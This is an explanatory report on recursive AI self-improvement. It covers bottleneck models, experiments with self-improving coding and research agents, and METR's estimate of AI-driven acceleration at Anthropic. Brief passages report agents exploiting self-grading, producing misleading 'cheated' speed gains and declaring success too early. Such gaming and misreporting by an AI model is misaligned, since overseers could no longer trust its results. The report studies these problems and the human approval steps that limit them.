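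The height of this cap depends heavily on σ. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight, and a laboratory multiplies its AI researchers while its chips stay the same.

| σ | Research input with 10 times the researchers | With 1,000 times the researchers | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 8.3 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | no cap |
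| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | no cap |

At σ = 0.5, complete automation barely doubles the research input. Efficiency could still rise forever in the growth model, but only as slowly as in the laboratory that never adds staff. At σ = 2, the shortage of chips hardly matters.

In a 2025 paper, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power. Researchers and computing power looked like good substitutes when Whitfill and Wu assumed that a useful experiment can stay the same size, but poor ones when they assumed that experiments have to grow with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings "inconclusive".

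The strength of the main reply to the objection depends on the same assumption. Better software reduces the compute needed for training, so if *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given quality. In effect, *E* rises along with *L*, and the cap rises with them. But if ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones, and the largest models keep growing, researchers have to use the saved compute for bigger experiments.

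There is some evidence that the gain from better algorithms depends on the size of the training run. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others found that algorithms have improved faster for very large runs than for small ones. In the extreme version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability equals the training compute *T* multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 then adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips.

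But researchers may have found such algorithms because they were looking for them. Laboratories have had more chips every year and little reason to study what they could do with a fixed number. If chips became scarce, or an AI had to improve itself on a fixed set of them, research might shift towards getting more out of small training runs, which academic groups already work on to some extent.

A laboratory could settle part of this by randomly giving some teams more researchers and others more chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive and suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. The answers would cover only doublings, while the compute objection concerns a thousandfold increase in researchers, which no laboratory has experienced.

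### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues also drop the assumption that AI does all the research. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of people, the training compute and every other outside input stayed the same. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires

*r* × *f* > 1

where *f* is the percentage by which research input rises when software efficiency rises by 1%. When AI does all the research, as in the earlier table, *f* is 1. While people still do part of it, *f* is usually smaller.

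They can't measure *f* directly, so they work it out in two parts using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI computes from many tests. The calculation goes like this:

1. They take *r* to be 1.
2. Across past models, each doubling of the computing power used in training went with a gain of about 4.5 points on the index. They assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect.
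3. With *r* at 1, a doubling of efficiency has to produce a doubling of research input. The 4.5 points must therefore double research productivity, which takes about 15% per point.
4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster.
5. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff said that a later Claude model made them four times as productive. Growing fourfold over 16 points works out at about 9% per point.

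Because 9% is less than 15%, they conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but are probably getting stronger. At 9% per point, doubling software efficiency raises research input by about 48%, whereas self-sustaining acceleration requires a 100% increase. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold over those 16 points.

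The fourfold figure is self-reported, and the researchers think it is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the gain in research as a whole, because part of the work is running experiments on chips. These errors make the loop look stronger than it is, so correcting them would strengthen the conclusion.

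The assumed growth of software efficiency could have the opposite effect. If we change only that number, the threshold moves as follows.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | *r* | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With tenfold growth, the highest published estimate, the threshold drops below 9% and the loop would be strong enough. But if the true productivity gain were only twofold, or about 4% per point, the loop would again be too weak. The published numbers therefore suggest that the loop is still too weak, but they don't rule out that it is strong enough.

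The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and AI has probably become more useful to researchers during that time. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine of the 16 points, the recent rate would have been about 15%, right at the threshold. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

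### Acceleration that runs out

Even if the loop became strong enough, it might not stay that way. Suppose computation takes up half the time needed to train a model, and AI can speed up only that half. Progress may be rapid at first, but by Amdahl's law training can become at most twice as fast until AI learns to speed up the other half. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and think such spurts are likely because AI will be better at improving some algorithms than others.

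Some parts of the work also have little room for improvement. If a program already runs at half the theoretical maximum speed of its chips, no amount of research can make it more than twice as fast on those chips. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still improve much further.

In a METR experiment from July 2026, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress had roughly levelled off by the time they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. People spent about $2,500 on each further 1% of speed, by their own estimates, and their returns fell much more slowly than the agents' did. This suggests that running more copies of the same AI adds little once it has found the easy improvements, though a more capable AI could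 still find others.

The loop might also improve only the skills it uses, which are those of AI research. Much of that research involves programs whose speed or accuracy a computer can measure, while other work may depend on data that is slow to collect. For example, a system could design training algorithms faster every month while its twenty-year business plans barely improve. However, narrow research might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, and then the progress would spread to other skills.

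Money creates another loop, which works in the other direction. A better AI earns more, and its developer can spend the income on chips and data for the next one. In the full model, the strengths of the research loop and the loops through income add up. The figures above give the research loop a strength of about 0.56, so the others would have to contribute at least 0.44 for progress to accelerate by itself. Cunningham and colleagues don't have the data to tell whether they do. They expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop. Local opposition can also delay construction, and in the first three months of 2026 it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

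### People as a slow input

In a human-directed loop, research also depends on people, and AI progress doesn't increase their number. Suppose that people and AI contribute equally to research, with σ = 1, and the number of people stays the same. A 1% rise in efficiency then raises research input by 0.5%, so *f* is ½ and progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2. At *r* = 1.2, with the assumptions of the first table, each doubling takes about a third longer than the one before. Ten doublings take 47 years, compared with less than six years when AI does all the research.

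The effect is more severe if only people can do some of the work, although a small human share may make little difference at first. If that work takes up 10% of the time in every research project, Amdahl's law limits research to ten times its original speed. With λ and β both at 1, ten doublings of efficiency would then take at least 102 years. If people did only 1% of the work, the minimum would be about ten years, roughly the same as for the fully automated loop at *r* = 1. But the next ten doublings would take more than 10,000 years, compared with another ten years for the automated loop.

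An operator could hire more people or hand more of their work to the AI as the delays grew. Cutting the human share of the work from 10% to 1% raises the maximum speed of research tenfold. The operator can get a long period of rapid progress without removing people completely, as long as their share keeps shrinking.

In Chen and colleagues' survey of 1,250 research papers, nearly all the systems judge their own changes automatically, while people audit the results and decide what to release. Like the weekly reviews in the earlier illustration, this human review limits how often new versions can appear but not how many there can be. It also rules out infinite growth by a fixed date, because each new version takes at least as long as a review.

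Choosing what to study is a larger obstacle. Chen and colleagues describe it as the bottleneck that keeps people involved, and it is difficult partly because no test can show which questions are worth answering. People will be able to keep up for a long time if one good choice can occupy the AI for months, but if the AI finishes each project in an hour and then needs someone to pick the next one, self-improvement can go only as fast as people can choose.

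## What experiments with self-improving programs have found

Since 2023, researchers have built programs that carry out the whole cycle of self-improvement on a small scale. Each program proposes a change to itself, makes it, and keeps it if it passes a check, without a person approving it. People set the goal in all of these experiments and built most of the evaluators. The programs differ in whether they may change the harness, the training data, the weights, or the method of finding improvements.

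An early example is the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses a short program, called an improver, that prompts a language model for better versions of another program and returns the one that scores highest. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code. With GPT-4, the rewritten improver did better on test problems than the original, and GPT-4 introduced search methods such as genetic algorithms into some versions. With the weaker GPT-3.5, repeated rewriting made the improver worse.

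### Agents that rewrite their harness

STOP had worked only on small algorithmic puzzles, as Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, pointed out. Their own system, SICA, does ordinary programming. Each round has three steps:

1. The newest agent works through a set of benchmark tasks, and the system records its score, running time and cost.
2. The system picks the best agent so far. The score counts for half of the rating, and time and cost for a quarter each.
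3. That agent studies the records of earlier versions, chooses something to improve and writes the next version.

The main test used 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source programs. SICA's score rose from 17% to 53% in 14 rounds, while the language models inside it stayed the same. The first version could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, so SICA wrote itself a tool for changing a few lines at a time. It later added a tool for finding where a program defines a name.

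SICA's gains were uneven. It scored 47% after nine rounds, 27% after thirteen and 51% after fifteen, the last round. With only 50 problems, luck can easily move a score by ten points, so we can't tell whether SICA was still improving after the ninth round. It also used the same problems to choose among its versions, so the scores don't show how well it would do on new ones.

Later reviews found flaws in the benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its problems had been in the training data of leading models. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. Leaked answers can't easily explain the rise in SICA's score, because it used the same models in every round. But its score of 53% is not a reliable measure of how many bugs it could fix.

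SICA gained much less in mathematics and science. One of the models inside it, o3-mini, scores 87% and 79% on the two tests by itself, while the whole system averaged only 76% at the start. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that extra instructions about how to reason interrupted a model that already reasoned well. A better harness can't help much on tasks that depend mostly on the model and that the model already does well.

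*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes the other well-known system from that year. The system is named after the Gödel machine but tests its changes instead of proving that they help. It keeps an archive of agents and picks one to modify in each round. It favours agents with high scores, but one with a mediocre score can still be picked and become the ancestor of a very good one. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, and from 14% to 31% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The full system did better than two controls, one in which the original agent wrote all the changes and one that kept no archive and always modified the latest version.

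Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) reran the Darwin Gödel Machine with a newer language model in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. They compared it with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants perform, and with their own system, ELITE. All three started from the same agent. The table gives the average of three runs.

| | SWE-bench Pro (60 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
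|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The Darwin and Huxley machines used the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to choose their changes. They improved greatly on those tasks but hardly at all on the other two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. In a single run with a second language model, the Darwin machine did slightly better, gaining six points on SWE-bench Verified and none on Polyglot.

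ELITE improves its agent without running new versions on benchmark tasks. In each of ten rounds, it examines the current agent's code, suggests seven improvements and builds a separate version for each. It then compares the code of the seven versions and combines the compatible changes into one new agent. Automatic checks confirm that this agent still runs, but they don't measure how well it programs. When the researchers removed the checks, the average score on the three benchmarks fell from 76% to 52%, below the starting agent's 63%.

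Most of ELITE's improvement came early. In a run the researchers examined closely, five of the ten rounds produced a new agent. The first of these rounds raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 60% to 81.7%. The other four together added only five points, and two of them made the agent worse. Six of the seven versions in the first successful round scored between 77% and 83% with a single improvement each, so the starting agent probably had weaknesses that were easy to fix.

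ELITE judges its changes using its language model's knowledge of what good software looks like, which the model learned from a great deal of human code. This knowledge provides the informative feedback that Schaul says a closed system needs. Because the model doesn't change, ELITE may run out of improvements it can recognise.

### What testing costs

In this comparison, the Darwin Gödel Machine needed 810 test runs, 43 hours and about $45 to produce its final agent. ELITE took five hours and cost about $8. Testing is expensive because the agent has to do a whole job in each test, and it may take many jobs to tell whether a change helped.

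Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured this overhead for agents that learn while they work. They gave two language models a series of 105 programming tasks and a series of 89 command-line tasks. On each task, an agent could use only what it had learned from earlier ones. Three of the learning methods tested possible changes by redoing old tasks. A much simpler method had the model revise a short note about its recent failures after every four tasks, and added the note to its later instructions untested. The table averages accuracy over the four combinations of model and task series. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

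| Method | Average accuracy | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 54.5% | 0.93 billion |
| Short note, no testing | 59.2% | 0.95 billion |
| Meta-Harness (rewrites the harness) | 57.1% | 2.55 billion |
| EvoSkill (builds a library of skills) | 55.4% | 3.04 billion |
| RRSI (rewrites the harness) | 54.9% | 2.73 billion |

The three methods that tested their changes used more tokens on improvement than on the tasks. Testing took 75% to 94% of the improvement tokens. Changes that no later task used took 24% to 53% of the improvement tokens.

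The differences in accuracy are small, and each comes from a single run. On one series, the note scored 78.7% and Meta-Harness 77.5%, a difference of one task out of 89. The series were also short. The programming tasks came in groups of 15, and the agents lost everything they had learned at the end of each group. A costly change therefore had few tasks over which to recover its cost, whereas an operator with millions of users could spread that cost over far more work. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can improve without the improvement justifying its cost, and that researchers should include the cost of the search when they compare methods.

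### Changing the training data and the weights

A language model can also help produce its own training data. In the Self-Taught Reasoner (2022), a model writes out solutions to problems, keeps the ones that reach the right answer, and trains on them. People supply the problems and the answers. *Harness-S* (2026) mentions two methods that rely less on people. In SEAL, a model generates the data for updating its own weights. Self-rewarding models also grade their own answers.

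Chen and colleagues find in their survey that self-training works in mathematics and programming but deteriorates where answers are hard to check. Models that grade themselves learn to exploit the grading.

In all these cases a standard training algorithm changes the weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a model edit its own weights directly. They gave Qwen3.5, an open language model with 27 billion weights, access to its weights and to its graded answers on mathematics problems. It could write code to change the weights and run the edited model on practice problems, but it couldn't use any training algorithm. In the main experiment, the researchers' software tested the finished edit on a separate set of practice problems, and the model then submitted or withdrew the edit.

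The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions. The best of the three edits it submitted raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. This edit increased one setting by 0.5 in every layer that uses linear attention, a method of keeping track of earlier text that needs little computation. The main effect was that fewer answers ran out of space. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without giving an answer. In an earlier session, the model finished only about a fifth of its answers, but 96% of those were correct. The edit therefore made the model more useful, but there is little evidence that it made the model better at mathematics.

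Smaller models from the same family failed. The one with 2 billion weights made no edits, while those with 4 and 9 billion added random noise to their weights and could no longer solve any problems. The 27-billion-weight model did better because it compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers, and dropped edits that its tests didn't support.

The researchers also gave the 27-billion-parameter model a damaged copy of itself, with eight rows of numbers replaced by noise. The copy solved none of the test problems. The model found the damaged part and raised the copy's accuracy to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. But it also altered 19 healthy parts of the network, and its tests didn't reveal the harm. If it had changed only the damaged part, the copy's accuracy would have been 55%.

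Every session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one and no edited model made edits of its own. The experiment therefore shows self-improvement but not recursive self-improvement. Fan and colleagues leave further rounds for future work.

### Improving a research agent

Writing better code is only part of AI research. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tried to improve an agent's ability to do research. Their system, AIDE², contains two agents. The first works on tasks such as training a model or designing an algorithm, and tries many solutions within a fixed budget. The second rewrites the first agent's code and measures how well the new version does. The system chooses which version to keep using a test that the first agent never sees while it works, which makes cheating harder.

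AIDE² ran for eight days without human help and proposed 99 rewrites. Seven set a new best score, and the agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Of two more runs, one accepted two rewrites and the other accepted four.

The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence by itself. If the rewrites made no difference and the grades varied only by luck, the best grade would still rise about four times, on average, over 100 rewrites. Results on new tasks are better evidence because those tasks weren't used to select the rewrites. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on four outside benchmarks. One of them required improving a physics-based weather forecasting program, which was unlike anything in the selection tasks. An agent from the middle of the run did best on this benchmark and one other,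 so later versions weren't better at everything.

The most important changes were to how the agent searched. The original kept refining its best solution even after it stopped making progress. The final version switched between five strategies and regularly tried a new one on the best solution so far. It also read a short summary of its earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts up to 50 times shorter on some benchmarks and left more of the budget for trying solutions.

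The final agent also cheated less. The researchers asked it to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips, then checked whether the gains held up when the programs ran as part of a larger job. The original agent's apparent gains were misleading in 55% of 38 cases, and the final agent's in 32%. The human-built agent's figure was 39%, only about three cases more than the final agent's.

### Whether the improved system is better at improving

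A higher score on programming or research tasks doesn't settle whether self-improvement is recursive. A direct test would go as follows:

1. Take an agent and its improved successor.
2. Give both the same program to improve, with the same language model and the same budget.
3. Compare the programs they produce on tasks that neither has used.
4. Repeat this often enough to rule out luck.

If the successor produces a better program than its predecessor, it is better at making improvements. Both agents need the same budget because otherwise one could produce the better program just by trying more changes.

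Srikanth and colleagues ran a test of this kind, which they call the ignition test. In the eight-day run, the human-built agent had written all 99 rewrites, so the improved agents had done none of the rewriting. For the ignition test, the researchers made the best agent from the first half of that run the editor in three new 50-step runs. The human-built agent was the editor in three other runs. Both editors worked on the same starting agent.

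The average final grades were 0.780 with the improved editor and 0.782 with the human-built one. Grades came close to their final level after about 20 steps with the improved editor, compared with about 40 with the human-built one, which might mean that the improved editor found improvements faster. But there were only three runs with each editor, and they varied too much to show this. The researchers call the result inconclusive and say that more runs, with a full set of outside tests for each final agent, would cost too much.

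Other experiments provide only partial evidence.

| System | What made the later changes | Comparison with an older editor |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The rewritten improver | Better than the original with GPT-4, worse with GPT-3.5, on small puzzles |
| SICA | The best agent so far | None |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agents from the archive | Better than a control in which the original agent made every change |
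| ELITE | The same language model throughout | None |
| Self-rewriting | The original model | None |
| AIDE² | The human-built agent | No clear difference in separate runs |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's control experiment comes closest to showing a recursive gain in a realistic setting, since an agent that is better at fixing bugs is also likely to be better at changing its own code. In the later comparison, however, the machine's gains barely carried over to new benchmarks, so its agents may have become better at editing code only for a narrow set of tasks.

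*Harness^2* (2026) describes a system in which the improver updates its own harness with what it learns while improving an agent for one task, and uses those lessons to guide later improvements. This makes the loop recursive in design, but showing a recursive gain would still require comparing the later improver with the earlier one.

### Research without a score

People had given all these programs a precise goal, such as solving more problems or getting a higher grade. But researchers often begin with a question and no agreed way to score the answer. Some systems attempt this kind of work, such as The AI Scientist, which proposes an idea, runs the experiments, writes a paper and reviews it.

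Srikanth and colleagues summarise several studies of such systems. Agents can attempt every stage of a project, but they may drift from their original plan when writing the code, or declare success too early. Reviewers can judge a language model's ideas to be more novel than those of human experts, but the advantage narrows once someone carries the ideas out.

Chen and colleagues add that automated researchers write fluent papers whose claims are hard to check. This fits a wider pattern in their survey, in which researchers have demonstrated more self-improvement where the evaluator is more reliable. The survey ranks evaluators from formal proof checkers, the most reliable, down to a model's opinion of its own work. Nearly all the papers it covers study improvement against a fixed standard. Chen and colleagues also describe "scientific amnesia", in which automated research systems get better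 results from one project to the next but build up no lasting knowledge of how to do research. The evidence they review shows no sign of unlimited self-improvement, and they find that very few researchers are working on how to measure self-improvement reliably.

### Which of these systems are tools

SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine, ELITE and AIDE² are agents with fixed goals that they did not choose. They write and run code, and they adopt their own changes if those pass the checks. People decided what the agents could use and when each experiment would end.

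STOP's improver is closer to a tool, because it receives one program and returns another. In the experiments, though, each round used the previous round's result without a person's approval, so the loop was autonomous. The language model that edits its own weights works as an agent during a session, but people can test the resulting edit before they install it. Fan and colleagues recommend that a person confirm every new version before anyone uses it.

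An operator could add the same approval step to the other systems, often with little extra work. In its main run, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and adopted seven over eight days. A person could have approved all seven by making less than one decision a day on average, while the system tested and discarded the rest by itself.

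## How far AI already speeds up the building of AI

The laboratories that build large AI models are the closest real example of a human-directed loop. Their researchers choose the goals and decide what goes into the next model, and AI does a growing share of the work in between. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) is the most detailed account of how much this helps.

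METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its Claude models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR considered the estimate very uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised if the true rate were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

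METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied a long list of private records. The records covered the test scores of unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staff numbers, the amount of code staff produced and spending on running AI agents. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, reproduces the list. Anthropic turned down a few requests. It paid nothing for the assessment but let METR use its models for free.

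In exchange for this access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. The full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic took out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make the work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster too.

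METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Most, but not all, of its team on the project accepted the estimate of a doubling, but they and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to fit the private evidence together.

### Two years of progress in one

The main evidence that Anthropic left in is its models' scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores began rising faster around October 2025. METR estimated that they have since risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

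Part of the change is visible only in models that Anthropic hasn't released. Three of these finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's figure includes the newer models, so it is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had given in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (a document in which a developer describes how it tested a model). thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single large step and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

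Toby Ord makes a related objection, which Luisa Rodriguez describes in a podcast episode for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic hadn't removed, not the main reason for METR's conclusion.

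The comparison with other companies also gives a smaller number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news article on the assessment, gives METR's results for different analysis methods.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
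| METR, main index estimate | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Ord, allowing for the larger training run | 1.4 times |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

All of these estimates are above 1, so the acceleration is fairly well supported, but its size is much less certain. METR suggests that the figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results understated its progress, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies'. If Anthropic was unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, part of the doubling is a return to the normal pace rather than a speedup across the field.

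The index also depends on tasks that are easy to grade, and in the experiments with self-improving programs, progress was greatest where answers were easy to check. A company could therefore double its rate of progress on the index and gain much less on a task such as planning a research programme. The index could also understate progress. Rodriguez reports that models' scores on mathematics tests have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve decades-old open problems in mathematics.

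### What AI does and what people do

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, and much less by contributing on its own. Rodriguez quotes one researcher who had seen promising directions emerge because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". If Claude can write the code for ten ideas in a day, a researcher can try them all and pursue the best, instead of choosing one and spending a week programming it. This brings the next discovery sooner even when the researcher supplies the ideas and makes the final choice.

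Anthropic has published two figures that suggest a larger role for AI. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its shared software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This figure doesn't measure how difficult or useful the code was, or how carefully an engineer read it before merging.

In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a piece of work if Claude does it from beginning to end while people supervise. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of each piece Claude had done, so the figure depends on how well Claude can judge its own contribution.

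Claude's 26% share of the work also doesn't measure its share of the progress. Suppose all work counts equally, people do the other 74% as fast as before, and Claude's work is all extra. Total output is then 100/74 of what people would produce alone, an increase of 35%. If AI has doubled the pace, most of the gain must come from helping people with the work they still lead, or from a few contributions worth far more than the average. McCandlish's summary of METR's findings supports the first explanation, because he wrote that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

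Other evidence from 2026 supports this. In July, Kirgis and colleagues reported that AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. In October, RAND, a policy research institute, found that among AI systems whose developers had disclosed how they work, none sets its own research agenda.

AI can therefore speed up its own development without autonomy. Claude often acts as an agent within a task, running programs, reading the errors and trying again. But if people choose the task and decide whether to adopt the result, Claude is a tool in its own improvement. Anthropic wants better models to sell and use, and Claude helps make them. This fits the argument for tool improvement, in which an operator has the motive and a tool does much of the work.

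### Eight times the code

Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Their research output must have grown by less than that, because researchers also choose problems, plan experiments and interpret results. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the increase using several standard economic models of how code combines with the rest of a researcher's work. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. In every model, AI coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output.

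An example shows why the models agree. Suppose a researcher used to spend half her time on code and half on everything else, and now produces eight times as much code. We can combine the two kinds of work with the same formula economists use for researchers and chips, where σ measures how easily one input replaces the other. The researcher divides her time to get the most done.

| σ | How much faster coding has become | Share of time she now spends on code | Research output |
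|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

If code is of little use without other work, a programmer spends most of the time she saves on that other work, so she will write eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast. If code can easily replace other work, a smaller speedup is enough, because she moves most of her time into coding. Her total output is almost the same in both cases.

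Other assumptions matter more. If AI writes two lines where a person would have written one, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and the middle row falls to 2 times. If instead coding originally took up a quarter of her work, that row falls to 1.7 times. A reader of Kwa's post argued that if every experiment needs a fixed proportion of code and other work, a researcher whose work was originally half coding could never use more than twice as much code, however fast she could write it. If she wrote eight times as much, most of the code would be waste.

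Kwa presented both the assumptions and the conclusion as his own opinion, and noted that others at METR disagree. He said Claude had checked his mathematics but no other human had. His model is useful mainly because it shows what we would need to know to turn a count of code into a measure of research, including how verbose the new code is and how much of it anyone uses.

### What employees report

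Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, staff who used Anthropic's best unreleased model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. A few months earlier, they had given about half that for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that people put little effort into their answers, and that a gain for one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

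Earlier surveys at Anthropic had similar problems. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question the staff had answered and how long they had spent on it. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised another survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

Measured gains have been much smaller than reported ones. In February, METR (2026) published an update on experiments in which developers of open-source software did some tasks with AI and some without. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. When some of the same developers later took part again, tasks took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). For newly recruited developers, the saving was only 4%, and that interval also included zero. The true gains may have been larger, because the people and tasks that AI helped most were more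 likely to drop out of the experiment. The results are also too old to show what Anthropic's staff could do in October 2026, but they are a good reason not to take a reported 12-fold gain literally.

There is a further step from a researcher's output to the company's progress, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a model, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes up, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

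*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *L* is research labour, including work by AI, and *C* is the computing power available for research. If labour doubles and the chips stay the same, progress is only 1.46 times as fast. To double the speed, labour has to rise 3.5-fold. If Anthropic's staff really did 12 times as much research, the formula would put progress at 3.9 times the speed it would have without AI, about twice the acceleration that METR measured. Either the polls exaggerate, or much of the extra work goes into things that don't hold up the next model.

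### What caused the acceleration

Anthropic trains its models with more computing power every year. This growth was already contributing to progress before October 2025, so it can explain the acceleration only if it sped up. Suppose training compute grew fourfold a year both before and after that date. At 4.5 index points per doubling, the figure Cunningham and colleagues used, this would add nine points a year in both periods and leave the slope of the line unchanged. To add 18 points a year, compute would have had to grow 16-fold a year.

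METR saw Anthropic's training compute figures and was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is read as a simple share, and Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one year, AI provides 0.8 of the extra year and other causes provide 0.2. Without AI's help, Anthropic would then progress about 1.2 times as fast as before.

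Some of the reasons for this guess are public. According to Rodriguez, progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR doubted these could explain why it lasted. METR accepted that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but thought AI's share had grown since. Most of the remaining evidence for the 80% is in the part that Anthropic removed, so outsiders can't judge how well it supports the number.

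In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger proposed instead that Anthropic may have benefited from the same kind of training that had helped OpenAI a year earlier. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem in steps. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up in this way until late 2025.

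This is a strong objection because OpenAI's line stayed steep after 2024. A new training method can evidently raise the pace for a long time, so Anthropic's lasting acceleration doesn't show that AI caused it. If the training method caused it, Anthropic's progress should continue at about the new rate. If help from AI caused it, the rate should keep rising as the models get better, unless something else slows progress. METR saw some evidence that certain growth rates had risen further in recent months, but a few months of data aren't enough to decide between these explanations.

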